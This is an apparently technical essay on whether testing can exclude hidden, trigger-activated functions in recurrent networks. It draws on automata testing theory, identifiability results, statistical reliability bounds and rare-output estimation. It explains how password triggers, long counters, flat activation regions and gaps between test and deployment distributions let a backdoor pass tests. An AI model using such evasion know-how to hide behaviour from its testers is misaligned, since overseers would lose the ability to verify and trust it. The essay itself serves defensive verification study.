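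Comparing a network with a finite-state machine remains NP-hard even when the texts have bounded length, and Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this also applies to LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision. Their network needs only two bits per number and gives the same probabilities whatever it has read. The difficulty comes from the finite-state machine, which can produce one text along many random paths, so the text's probability is a sum over all of them. Fixed precision therefore removes the undecidability, but the comparison remains computationally hard.

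### One algorithm for every network

A question about networks can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many of them. For any single network, a correct algorithm exists, because either the program that prints "follows the specification" or the program that prints "departs from the specification" is right. For a finite set of networks, a table of the right answers would be a correct algorithm. The difficulty is finding out which answers are right, and undecidability does not imply that nobody can.

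An algorithm that may also answer "don't know" can be useful without ever being wrong. It might recognise networks whose output weights are all 0, along with many less trivial cases. Dantsin and Wolpert compare the situation to program verification, where engineers have produced verified software even though the general problem is undecidable.

*On the Non-Existence of a Universal Learning Algorithm for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wiklicky, 1993) proves a similar result about training, that no algorithm can find a correct set of weights for every network architecture and every task. Its networks include units that multiply their inputs, which the plain update rule lacks. Engineers have still trained recurrent networks successfully for decades, because they did not need an algorithm that works in every case.

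The second half of premise 3, that a finite test suite is a procedure in the sense of premise 2, is correct for devices that always answer. If some finite suite gave certain exclusion for a class of such devices, an algorithm could take the description of any device in the class, run it on the suite, and decide whether it follows the specification. The argument from Turing-completeness is therefore right that if conformity is undecidable for such a class, no finite suite gives certain exclusion for it.

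But that conclusion does not depend on Turing-completeness. For example, suppose a correct device outputs 0 at every step, and a faulty one outputs 1 at a single step and 0 at all others. Each faulty device is a finite-state machine that counts up to a certain number, which an algorithm could read off the machine's description. No finite test suite can exclude all the faulty devices, because the 1 may come after the longest test ends. *A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) gives the broader result that finite-state machines have, in general, no complete finite test suite if their number of states is unlimited. Yet an algorithm that is given the descriptions of two such machines can compare them quickly.

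Powerful devices can also be easy to test. Rodríguez and colleagues consider all programs that compute either a strictly increasing or a strictly decreasing function of the integers, where the specification requires an increasing one. There are infinitely many such functions, many of which no finite-state machine can compute. But testing a program on the inputs 3 and 5 is always enough to tell whether it is correct. They conclude that finite testability depends on how simple the border between correct and incorrect devices is.

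| Class of devices | Algorithm that has the description | Finite test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Programs for strictly increasing or strictly decreasing functions | Exists | Two tests are enough |
| Finite-state machines with any number of states | Exists | None |
| Networks with unlimited precision and one output per letter | None | None |
| The same networks, with a description of at most b bits | Exists for each b | Exists for each b |

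The argument from Turing-completeness uses a theorem about the class in the third row to draw a conclusion about one network. That network also belongs to the class in the fourth row if b is large enough to describe it.

### A finite suite that no algorithm can find

For any b, there is a finite test suite that every faulty network fails if its weights, written as fractions, take at most b bits in total. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) descriptions of at most b bits, so there are only finitely many such networks. For each faulty one, the suite includes a sequence on which it departs from the specification.

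Schubert (1974), in *Representative Samples of Programmable Functions*, applied this argument to computer programs in general. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set, and that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set. The worst case can be far higher, as with the password devices, which require one test for every possible password.

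No algorithm can compute such a suite from b. Suppose one could, for the specification "output 0 at every step". We could then find out whether a Turing machine M ever stops by building a network that acts as the alarm for M, counting the bits in its description, computing the suite for that number of bits, and running the network on it. The network would pass exactly when M never stops, so this procedure would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

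Only the length of the tests makes the suite impossible to compute. Schubert proves that a bound on a program's length gives a computable bound on the number of tests, if one leaves out redundant tests, but that no algorithm can compute a bound on the size of the tests. For the networks here of at most b bits, fewer than 2^(b+1) tests are enough. If a tester also knew a length L within which every faulty network of this size shows its fault, they could run all sequences of up to L letters. But no computable function of b is large enough to serve as L for every b.

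The busy beaver numbers give an idea of how long the tests must be, because a tester has to run the alarm for M for as many letters as M takes steps. Among the Turing machines with five states and two tape symbols that stop when started on an empty tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps, a result mathematicians finished proving only in 2024. With six states, one such machine takes more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10^10^10 and so on). Chen and colleagues' network grows only in proportion to the number of states, so going from five states to six adds few units but makes the necessary test longer than anyone could ever run.

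The theory of program testing has long distinguished between the existence of a test suite and the means to find it. Cherniavsky and Smith (1987), in *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing*, look for a finite sample of a function's values that allows programs in a given set to be ruled out with certainty. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) note that when the specification is itself a program, testing means proving, or giving probabilistic evidence, that two programs are equivalent.

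Cherniavsky and Smith compare testing with inductive inference, in which an algorithm has to find a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Testing also requires knowing when enough examples have been seen. For the devices that output 0 except possibly at one step, an algorithm could eventually find the right answer in every case by guessing "always 0" until it saw a 1 and then correcting its guess. But if a device outputs 0 forever, no finite number of observations can confirm this. Schubert overlooks this difference in his introduction, where he infers from a theorem about such learning algorithms that a finite sample distinguishes each function from all the others in its class, which is false for the class of devices above.

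Schubert's theorem avoids the difficulty by considering only the shortest programs. Every computable function has a finite sample such that all the shortest programs that agree with the sample compute the function correctly. A hidden function normally makes a program longer, because the program needs extra instructions to recognise the trigger. A tester who knew that the network was the smallest one consistent with a suitable set of tests could therefore rule out hidden functions. But engineers usually fix the number of units before training, and ordinary training does not search for the smallest network that would work.

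With fixed precision, a sufficient test length can be computed. On an input that only repeats the letter a, a network whose hidden state has s bits in total must return to an earlier hidden state within 2^s steps and then repeat itself forever, so an alarm that has not gone off by then never will. For a network of 40 units with 32 bits each, s is 1,280, so the bound is 2^1,280, or about 10^385, steps.

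## When a finite test suite is enough

Fixed precision limits the number of hidden states, and this limit determines how long a tester must wait for the alarm. The limit also lets the tester build a complete test suite, meaning one that every faulty device within the limit fails. The size of this suite grows exponentially with the number of states the device may have beyond those in the specification. A tester who instead knows the network's architecture and can read its outputs with unlimited precision needs only a few thousand tests for a network of moderate size, but this result doesn't hold if the hardware rounds its numbers.

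### Moore's two results

Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but could be told apart by a further one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains the proof by noting that the transitions the tester has seen may be all the machine has, or may belong to a larger machine whose other states the experiment never reached. Finite experiments can therefore set a lower limit on the number of states but not an upper limit.

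A few short tests show, for example, that the two-unit network has at least three states: one before the first letter, one after a first a, and one after a first b. No amount of testing could show that it has no fourth state, so an upper limit has to come from another source, such as the designer or the hardware's data sheet.

With such a limit, a tester can use Moore's other result, that if two states of a machine with r states ever respond differently, they do so on some input of at most r − 1 letters. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, this bound cannot be lowered. The bound follows from grouping the states by their responses to all sequences of one letter, then of two letters, and so on. Each additional letter either splits a group or leaves all the groups unchanged, and once a letter changes nothing, no further letter can. Since the states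 start in one group and can form at most r groups, the splitting ends after at most r − 1 letters.

Two machines with n and m states can be treated as one machine with n + m states and two possible starting points. If the two machines behave differently, they do so on some input of at most n + m − 1 letters. A tester who knows that the device has at most m states could therefore run every sequence of that length and be certain of the result.

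The number of such sequences is k^(n+m−1), where k is the number of input symbols. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) mentions a model of the TCP server in FreeBSD 10.2, the part of the operating system that handles internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. If the device under test may have two more states than the model, the tester would need 13^111 sequences, or about 4 × 10^123.

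### Building a complete suite

Most of those sequences are redundant because they check the same transitions. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently developed what is now called the W-method, which leaves out most of them. In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) describe three stages that most later methods share. The tester finds a sequence that reaches each state of the specification, adds every possible short continuation, and then appends sequences that distinguish the states.

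A turnstile, one of Vaandrager and Melse's examples, is a good specification for trying this. It has two states and two inputs, a coin (c) and a push on the bar (p).

| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | Output "nothing", go to Unlocked | Output "locked", stay in Locked |
| Unlocked | Output "nothing", stay in Unlocked | Output "free", go to Locked |

The empty sequence reaches Locked and the sequence c reaches Unlocked. A push distinguishes the two states, because it produces "locked" in one and "free" in the other. The continuations are all sequences of up to m − n + 1 letters. If the device has at most two states, as many as the specification, the continuations are the empty sequence, c and p.

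Putting the pieces together and dropping every test that is only the beginning of a longer one leaves three tests.

| Test | Correct outputs | Transitions it checks |
|---|---|---|
| p, p | locked, locked | A push leaves a locked turnstile locked |
| c, c, p | nothing, nothing, free | A second coin leaves it unlocked |
| c, p, p | nothing, free, locked | A coin unlocks it, and a push then locks it again |

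No faulty device with at most two states passes all three tests. A push at the start produces "locked" and a push after a coin produces "free", so the device must have at least two states, and by assumption it has no more. The tests then show the output and next state for each of the four transitions, which completely describes the device.

Now let the device have up to three states. If it has a third, some single letter must lead there from one of the two states that the tester can already reach. A further letter is necessary to try out what happens there, so the continuations now have up to two letters. In general, m − n letters are enough to reach every extra state, and one more tests the transitions out of it. For the turnstile the suite grows to six tests:

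- p, p, p
- p, c, p
- c, c, c, p
- c, c, p, p
- c, p, c, p
- c, p, p, p

All this assumes that the tester can return the device to its start state between tests. Yannakakis calls this a reliable reset, meaning one that works in the device and not just in the specification. A recurrent network running as a program is easy to reset by copying the start values into its hidden state. In a device that runs continuously and cannot be reset, an input from one test may still affect the next.

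### What extra states cost

Each extra state doubles the number of tests for the turnstile, because there are two input symbols.

| Extra states | Tests | Letters in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 56 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 38,912 |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10^30 | 3.9 × 10^32 |

*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) gives a worst-case total on the order of k^(m−n+1) × n^3 letters for any specification with n states and k input symbols, where the device has at most m states. Ignoring constant factors, a specification with four states and two input symbols needs about 131,000 letters if the device may have ten extra states, and about 1.6 × 10^32 if it may have a hundred. At a billion letters per second, a computer would finish the shorter suite in a fraction of a millisecond and the longer one in about five quadrillion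 years.

Larrauri and Bloem's formula is n^2 × m × k^(m−n+1), which gives a figure 26 times higher in the case with a hundred extra states. The two formulas differ because they use different estimates of a test's length. Reaching a state takes up to n − 1 letters, the continuation has up to m − n + 1, and distinguishing the states takes up to n − 1 more, so a test can have up to n + m − 1 letters. Counting its length as roughly n is reasonable only if the device has few extra states.

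The suite can still be far smaller than one that tries all long sequences. For the TCP server with two extra states, k^(m−n+1) × n^3 is about 370 million letters, whereas the exhaustive suite had 10^123 sequences. The size now grows exponentially only with the number of extra states, and polynomially with the number of states in the specification.

No method can remove that exponential factor, because a few extra states are enough to build the password device, and its tester has to try every combination. Larrauri and Bloem note that the W-method is already optimal in the worst case, and that later techniques improve only its last stage, the distinguishing sequences.

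### The state count of a real network

A recurrent network with 64 units and 32 bits per unit is tiny by current standards, but its 2,048 bits of hidden state allow at most 2^2048 states, or about 3 × 10^616. With that value for m, the number of tests in the W-method's suite would itself have about 10^616 digits. The upper bound is valid and the suite is finite and complete, but a tester can't use either in practice.

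The true number of states may be far lower, because many combinations of bits never occur in any run, and many that do may lead to the same behaviour. But by Moore's theorem, the tester cannot find this out through black-box tests. Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume a small number of extra states, since every additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Smetsers and colleagues say that an upper bound on the number of states is hard or even impossible to determine in practice.

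Typical machines with randomly chosen transitions are much easier to test than these worst cases, because two different states soon lead to different outputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a bound for finding out which of two possible states a machine started in. For almost all machines with r states, two inputs and two outputs, an input of log₂ log₂ r + 4 letters is enough. For r = 2^2048, that is 15 letters, compared with 2^2048 − 1 in the worst case.

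But a network with a hidden function follows the specification almost everywhere, either because someone designed it to or because training adjusted its weights until it did, so it is not a random machine. The states that matter behave like states of the specification on nearly every continuation, so they are the exceptions that "almost all" leaves out.

A counter is perhaps the simplest exception. Suppose a device follows its specification for 2^64 steps and then changes its output. It needs 64 bits to hold the count, which is 1/32 of the hidden state of the 64-unit network. The input doesn't matter, so a single test would expose the fault if it ran for more than 2^64 steps, but that would take about 585 years at a billion steps per second. Limiting the length of the tests therefore makes the counter impossible to catch, although it helps with the password device, which needs very many short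 tests.

Shorter counters have caused trouble in practice. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to regularly switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, which could shut down all the generators at once. A counter of hundredths of a second reaches 2^31 after about 248.6 days, which is probably where the figure comes from. Regular resets also work for counters in recurrent networks. If a program restores the network's start state every million steps, its behaviour after the millionth step no longer matters.

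In practice, testers often give up on completeness and sample from the suite. Smetsers and colleagues did this in a 2016 competition to find which error states in a set of programs were reachable. They used an algorithm to infer a finite-state machine from each program's outputs, then tested the machine with random sequences whose middle part averaged eleven letters. Separately, they ran a fuzzer, which randomly changes inputs and keeps those that run new parts of the code. The fuzzer found more reachable errors overall, although it missed some that the other method found, so some of the inferred machines were incomplete even though they had passed their tests.

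### Replacing the state bound

Frederick Hennie, who developed the theory of such tests in the 1960s, wrote in 1964 that more work was needed before testers could allow for many extra states. Vaandrager and Melse address this by limiting how far the extra states are from states that the specification's access sequences reach, instead of limiting their number. In the turnstile, those sequences are the empty sequence and c. A maximum distance, or depth, of 1 means that every state of the device is at most one letter away from a state that one of them reaches.

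A small depth allows many states, because the number of states can multiply with every letter. For the TCP server, a depth of 2 allows devices with up to 9,309 states, compared with 55 in the specification. The W-method produces the same suite for depth 2 as for two extra states, or 57 in total. Vaandrager and Melse thus prove that the suite for 57 states gives a much stronger guarantee than its users knew. They prove the same for two refinements of the W-method called Wp and HSI. The class also includes every device, of any size, in which two of the access sequences lead to equivalent states, because the suite detects this fault too.

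Three newer methods that produce smaller suites do not have this property. One of them, SPYH, gives these five tests for a turnstile with at most three states:

- c, c, c, p
- c, c, p, p
- c, p, p, p
- p, c, p, c, p
- p, p, p

Vaandrager and Melse found a turnstile with five states and depth 1 that passes all five tests but fails on c, p, c, p. One such turnstile works normally unless the first two inputs are a coin and then a push. In that case, it lets one person through and then stays locked no matter how many coins people insert. The W-method's suite for three states contains c, p, c, p, so it detects the fault. The newer method could leave that sequence out because it is redundant for devices with up to three states.

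The new assumption does not help with deep faults. If the specification has a single state and the device has a ten-letter password, the state that the password unlocks is ten letters from the start. The tester therefore has to allow a depth of 10 and try all 26^11 eleven-letter continuations. The 64-bit counter has a depth of 2^64. Whether many real faults are shallow is an open question that Vaandrager and Melse list for future research.

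Hübner and colleagues took software for an airbag controller and for a train's speed monitor, introduced faults automatically, and compared complete test suites with random testing. The complete suites found considerably more of the faults, including some outside the class they were guaranteed to catch. This suggests that systematic tests are worth running even when nobody can justify the assumption that any faults belong to that class, although automatically generated faults may well differ from faults that someone hides on purpose.

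Knowing what supplies the device's inputs can also help. Larrauri and Bloem consider a device that receives its inputs only from another component, whose workings the tester knows. The tester can skip any sequence that this component cannot produce. In their experiments, the combined system had up to a thousand states, and their method did notably better than black-box techniques. A recurrent network that reads only the output of a known, fixed filter is one example. A trigger that the filter never lets through is harmless as long as the filter stays in place.

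### A known architecture with exact outputs

A network's weights determine its behaviour, so we can count possible weights instead of states. Suppose the 64-unit network reads two real numbers at each step and produces one output. Its matrices, constants, start state and output sum contain 4,417 numbers. At 32 bits each, there are at most 2^141,344 such networks. One well-chosen test is enough to rule out each faulty network, so about 10^42,549 tests would be enough. That is far too many to run, but far fewer than the number from counting states, which has 10^616 digits. The tests might still have to be very long.

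The situation is much better with exact real numbers, even though there are then infinitely many such networks. Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag showed in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993) that two networks with the same input-output behaviour must have essentially the same weights. They have the same number of units, and renumbering units and reversing signs turns one network into the other. Reversing signs makes no difference when σ is tanh, a common choice, because tanh(−v) = −tanh(v), so the minus signs on the weights into and out of a unit cancel.

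There are about 2 × 10^108 ways to renumber 64 units and reverse their signs, and all of them give the same function, so a tester who only cares about behaviour can ignore the differences. The theorem holds if the weights meet certain conditions, for example that no two units have the same input weights up to sign. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions with probability 1, but somebody who designs a network by hand can violate them.

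Albertini and Sontag's theorem requires comparing the networks' outputs on every possible input, so it does not provide a finite test suite. Sontag (2002) provides one in *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification*. An experiment consists of applying an input and measuring an output exactly. If r numbers determine the system, almost any 2r + 1 experiments distinguish every pair of parameter settings that any experiment could distinguish. Only the experiments have to be generic, not the parameters, and randomly chosen experiments are generic with probability 1. For the network above, this would mean 8,835 experiments.

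The number comes from counting dimensions. Each pair of parameter settings has 2r numbers, so the pairs form a 2r-dimensional space. Each experiment gives one equation, which requires both systems to have the same output, and this normally reduces the dimension of the set of remaining pairs by one. After 2r experiments only isolated pairs remain, and one more experiment removes those. If the specification is fixed, only the device's r parameters can vary, so by the same count r + 1 experiments should be enough.

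The argument relies on the functions being analytic, meaning that a power series gives their exact values around every point. If two analytic functions agree on some interval, however short, they agree everywhere. An exact network built from analytic functions therefore can't match an analytic specification everywhere in one region of inputs and differ from it in another. A hidden function would change almost every output, though perhaps only in the hundredth decimal place.

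### Discrete time, letters and ReLU units

Both theorems are about systems that change continuously in time, but the recurrent networks described so far update in steps. Albertini and Sontag covered such networks in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (1993). Sontag's dimension count also applies to a tanh network that runs for a fixed number of steps on real-valued inputs, because its output is an analytic function of its weights and inputs. The same is true of LSTMs and GRUs, because their gates are analytic.

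The tests have to be long enough. In continuous time, a short stretch of an analytic output determines the rest, but this doesn't hold in discrete time. If a network passes its input along a chain of 64 units, nothing reaches the output for 64 steps, so shorter tests give no information about the last link in the chain.

Letters are a more serious problem because the theorem needs inputs that vary continuously, so that a generic choice exists. A network that reads the letters a and b has only 2^T inputs of length T, and a random choice among them may miss the ones that would reveal a hidden function. A tester with access to the numbers that encode the letters could feed in a mixture of 0.37 a and 0.63 b, but an ordinary user could not.

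ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, fall outside both theorems because the function has a kink at 0 and so is not analytic there. If a device computes tanh(x − θ), one exact output for any x determines θ. If it computes max(0, x − θ) instead, tests at x = 1, 2 and 3 all give 0 whenever θ is 3 or more. A device with θ = 5 would therefore pass these tests against a specification with θ = 50, yet differ from it on every input above 5. With one parameter (r = 1), these three tests are 2r + 1 experiments, and changing their inputs slightly would not help.

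In ReLU networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the behaviour unchanged, provided any weight from the unit to itself stays the same. This symmetry, like reversing signs, does not make testing harder. The flat part of the ReLU function does, because a unit can stay at exactly 0 on all the tests and become active only on the trigger. The clipping function in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks has two flat parts and causes the same problem.

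*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) nevertheless shows that the weights of ReLU networks can be recovered from their outputs. The networks it studies are feedforward, so they have no hidden state to carry from one step to the next. The method searches for inputs at which a unit switches on or off, because the change in the output's slope there reveals that unit's weights up to a scale factor. It recovered a network with 100,000 parameters using about three million queries. It can miss a unit that switches only at inputs far from those the search covers.

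### Rounding, tolerances and yes-or-no outputs

Rounding makes even tanh units flat over part of their range. Suppose a unit detects a trigger, and its weighted sum is at least 10 when the trigger is present and at most −10 when it is absent. In exact arithmetic, the unit's value at −10 is about 4 × 10^−9 above −1. This difference changes with the input, and a tester could work out the weights from enough such differences. In 32-bit floating point, tanh of anything below about −9.02 rounds to exactly −1. The unit then has the same value on every input without the trigger, so the outputs on those inputs contain no information about what would set it off.

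The 64-bit format only moves the limit to about −19. At any fixed precision, the number of possible networks is again finite, and 2r + 1 experiments no longer guarantee anything. The earlier count of one test per faulty network still applies.

Testers also tend to accept outputs that are close to the correct ones, since two correct programs may round differently. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) uses a thermostat example to show that this can invalidate the W-method's guarantee. Suppose one state should report 19 degrees and another 20, and the tester accepts an error of up to half a degree. A reading of 19.5 is then acceptable for both states, so the tester can't tell which one the device is in, as the method requires. Hierons and Mousavi restore the guarantee by choosing input sequences for which no output is acceptable for both states. In this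 example, the two correct readings would have to be more than one degree apart.

A network that only accepts or rejects its input reveals far less. Each answer is one bit, so N answers can distinguish at most 2^N devices. If a device accepts any input x above a threshold θ between 0 and 1, a tester can halve the interval containing θ with each test. After 20 tests, θ is known to within a millionth, but infinitely many values remain possible. For this device, that is nearly as good as knowing θ exactly, because the device can depart from the specification only on inputs within that interval.

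The halving works because the inputs are real numbers and the device has a single boundary between yes and no. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used the same basic idea to recover feedforward ReLU networks from their output labels alone, by searching along the boundaries between labels. A network that takes letters as input and outputs yes or no has no such boundary. If it contains a password, every wrong guess produces the same output, and knowing the architecture helps the tester only by limiting which passwords the weights can encode.

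## What a passed test suite shows in terms of probability

A complete test suite requires either a limit on the device's number of states or a known architecture with exact outputs, but statistical exclusion requires neither. The tester draws inputs at random, and if the network passes every test, the tester can calculate an upper bound on how often it departs from its specification. The bound is the same for a network with four hidden states as for one with 2^2048, but it applies only to inputs drawn the same way.

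### The 3/N bound

Let p be the probability that the network departs from the specification on an input drawn at random from the test distribution. The network passes one test with probability 1 − p and N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is 3/N or more, the chance of passing all N tests is at most e^(−3), slightly less than 5%. So a tester who sees no failure in N tests can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

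The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to catch a given fault. For a trigger that appears in one in 1,000 test inputs, Srivastava gets 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

After a million clean tests, p is below 3 in a million. If people use the network 100 million times a day on inputs of the same kind, there could be up to 300 departures a day. To lower that bound to one a day, the tester would need 300 million clean tests.

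The 95% describes the testing method. A network with p above 3/N would fail at least one test at least 95% of the time, but the probability that a particular network that passed has p above 3/N also depends on how common such networks were before testing. If a developer repairs a fault and reruns the same million tests, the bound no longer applies, because the repair may have fitted the network to those tests.

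Each test of a recurrent network has to be a whole sequence that begins from the start state. A sequence of a million letters produces a million outputs but counts as a single test, because one early event may determine everything that follows, as the first letter does in the two-unit network.

### Sequence length and other gaps in the distribution

Suppose no test is longer than 1,000 steps, and the network follows its specification for 1,000 steps but departs from it at step 1,001. Then p is 0, and the network will pass any number of tests. The 3/N bound is still correct, but it applies only to sequences of up to 1,000 steps.

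Drawing the lengths at random, with no upper limit, doesn't solve this. If each test sequence stops with probability 1/1,000 after every step, there is less than a 1% chance that any of a million tests will be longer than 18,500 steps. A network that changes its behaviour after that would almost certainly pass. Other distributions move this point further out, but every distribution over lengths has one for any given N. The practical remedy is again to reset the network regularly, here every 1,000 steps, so the tests cover all the lengths that occur in deployment.

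The bound weakens when testing and deployment differ in other ways. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, the network departs from the specification in deployment with probability below 3c/N. Suppose one in 1,000 of the self-driving car's test drives has snow, but a certain driver meets snow on every trip. If the snowy test drives are otherwise typical of that driver's trips, c is 1,000, and a million clean tests give a bound of 3 in 1,000 for this driver. The bound is this weak because only about 1,000 of the million tests had snow. No finite c exists for the fault at step 1,001, because testing never reaches that step.

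### Lower bounds on the tester's error

Srivastava asks how far off a tester's estimate of a network's risk in deployment must sometimes be. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how bad it is, and the risk is the average loss in deployment. The trigger has probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. L is the average loss with the trigger minus the average loss without it. If the network is perfect without the trigger and as bad as possible with it, L is 1 and the risk equals the trigger's probability in deployment.

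For a passive tester, who draws N inputs from the test distribution, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^N

for some network. The proof compares two networks, a safe one and one with a hidden function, which behave identically unless the trigger is present. With probability at least (1 − ε)^N, none of the tests contains the trigger. The tester then has no evidence about which network it is, so any guess is wrong half the time. The two risks are at least δL apart, and an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that. Half of a half gives the factor 1/4. (The proof counts no error at all when the guess is right. Counting it would double the bound.)

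Let ε be one in a million, δ one in a hundred, L = 1 and N = 100,000. The tests then miss the trigger with probability 0.905, and by Srivastava's bound the expected error is at least 0.0023. The 3/N bound from the same tests is 0.00003. A tester who used that as the deployment risk could underestimate it by a factor of more than 300, since the true risk may be 0.01. With ten million tests, Srivastava's bound falls to nearly zero, because the trigger would almost certainly come up. But if ε is 0, as with the fault at step 1,001, the bound remains δL/4 for every N, which is 0.05 if one deployed sequence in five runs past 1,000 steps.

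For an adaptive tester, who chooses each input in the light of earlier outputs, Srivastava's lower bound is

(εL/4)(1 − Nε).

The proof uses a random set of triggers that contains each input with probability ε, independently of the others. However the tester chooses inputs, each one is a trigger with probability ε, so the chance of finding any trigger in N tests is at most Nε. If the tester finds none, the outputs match those of the safe network.

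With the numbers above, this bound is about 0.0000002. It contains ε where the passive bound has δ, because a randomly chosen set of triggers is on average no more common in deployment than in testing. The theorem also assumes, without stating it, that deployment is spread over far more than N inputs. If users only ever entered the same 1,000 inputs, an adaptive tester could try them all and make no error.

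Srivastava constructs a case with cryptography in which a large gap between ε and δ defeats adaptive testers, but the conclusion that such a gap can defeat them only for computational reasons seems too strong. The password device creates the gap without cryptography if its users know the password. A million attempts will almost certainly miss the password, while δ is 1 for the people who use it. By the same reasoning as in the passive case, the expected error is then almost L/4. The adaptive theorem does not cover this case because it fixes the deployment distribution before it draws the triggers, so nobody in deployment can know them.

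These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained networks contain hidden functions. They also assume that a network with a hidden function behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. A real hidden function may affect the network's behavior even without the exact trigger. For instance, similar inputs may partly activate it, or it may slightly change the scores of outputs that are still correct. A tester who notices these effects can do better than the bounds suggest.

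### Reliability testing of ordinary software

Decades ago, engineers had a similar argument about whether anyone could show that safety-critical software was reliable enough for civil aircraft, which had to have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. That limit is less extreme than it looks, because it means a chance of about 10% that a given critical system fails catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

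Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. With a prior that expresses almost complete ignorance, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours with probability

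t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is 1/2. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To get an even chance of 10^9 hours, the tester would have to watch it run without failure for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years. A stronger prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a tester who needs an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe before starting that the program will last a million hours.

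Faults that very rarely cause errors are also common in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A single tester would almost never see such a fault, but the users of 5,000 copies would together see it about once a year.

Statistical testing is still useful. Littlewood and Strigini say that it often gives accurate predictions when the requirements are modest and the test cases are statistically representative of actual use. They mention a British guideline for nuclear power plants that forbids assuming a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, and many projects could run that many.

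Computers have also become much faster. If a small recurrent network can process a million test sequences per second, three billion tests take 50 minutes, and if all of them are clean, p is below 10^−9. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then about other things, such as the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle accepts a wrong output, three billion tests will not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading of their earlier work as setting a fixed limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5 on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

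If they rewrote the earlier paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on confidence in reliability claims. They also see advantages in using a separate quantity, the probability of perfection, which is the chance that a program has no faults. For a recurrent network, the corresponding quantity is the probability that it has no hidden function. Suppose a tester initially thinks the network is equally likely to have no hidden function or to have one with trigger probability ε. After N clean tests, the probability that it has none is 1/(1 + (1 − ε)^N).

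| Trigger probability in testing | Probability of no hidden function after a million clean tests |
|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 99.995% |
| 10^−6 | 73% |
| 10^−7 | 52% |
| 7 × 10^−15 (ten-letter password) | 50% |

Passing the tests is very good evidence against hidden functions with common triggers, but almost no evidence against those triggered by a password. When the trigger is rare, the probability that a hidden function exists depends almost entirely on the prior, and therefore on how likely training is to produce such a function.

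### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

A count of failures uses only whether each output was right or wrong. Many networks also compute a score for every possible output, and these scores show a tester how close the network came to giving a wrong output. Researchers have used such information to estimate the probability of outputs that would hardly ever appear in a direct test. Most of this work used transformer language models, but the basic ideas also apply to recurrent networks.

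Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a tester who sees no failures cannot tell whether the probability of failure is 10^−10 or 10^−20. One of their remedies is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a network gives a wrong output only if the first five letters are all z. With 26 equally likely letters, the probability is 8.4 × 10^−8, and a direct test would need about 12 million sequences to see the wrong output once on average. If the tester draws z half the time instead, about one sequence in 32 starts with five z's. Each of these hits gets a weight of (1/13)^5, because z is 13 times as common as in the original distribution in each of the five places. In 3,200 sequences there will be about 100 hits,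 and the sum of their weights divided by 3,200 is about 8.4 × 10^−8.

The tester has to know that z is the letter to try. Wu and Hilton search for promising inputs by calculating how each change to the input would affect the score of the target output. This works if part of the password raises the score a little. If the score doesn't change until the whole password is present, the calculation can't show which changes bring the input closer to it, and the estimate will almost certainly be 0.

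The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require finding a triggering input. One version runs the model on up to 65,536 random inputs and splits the internal values just before the output into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives up to 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are statistically independent and that the original runs contain the values needed to produce the rare output. If the unit that detects a trigger has the same value in every original run, it also has that value in every artificial case.

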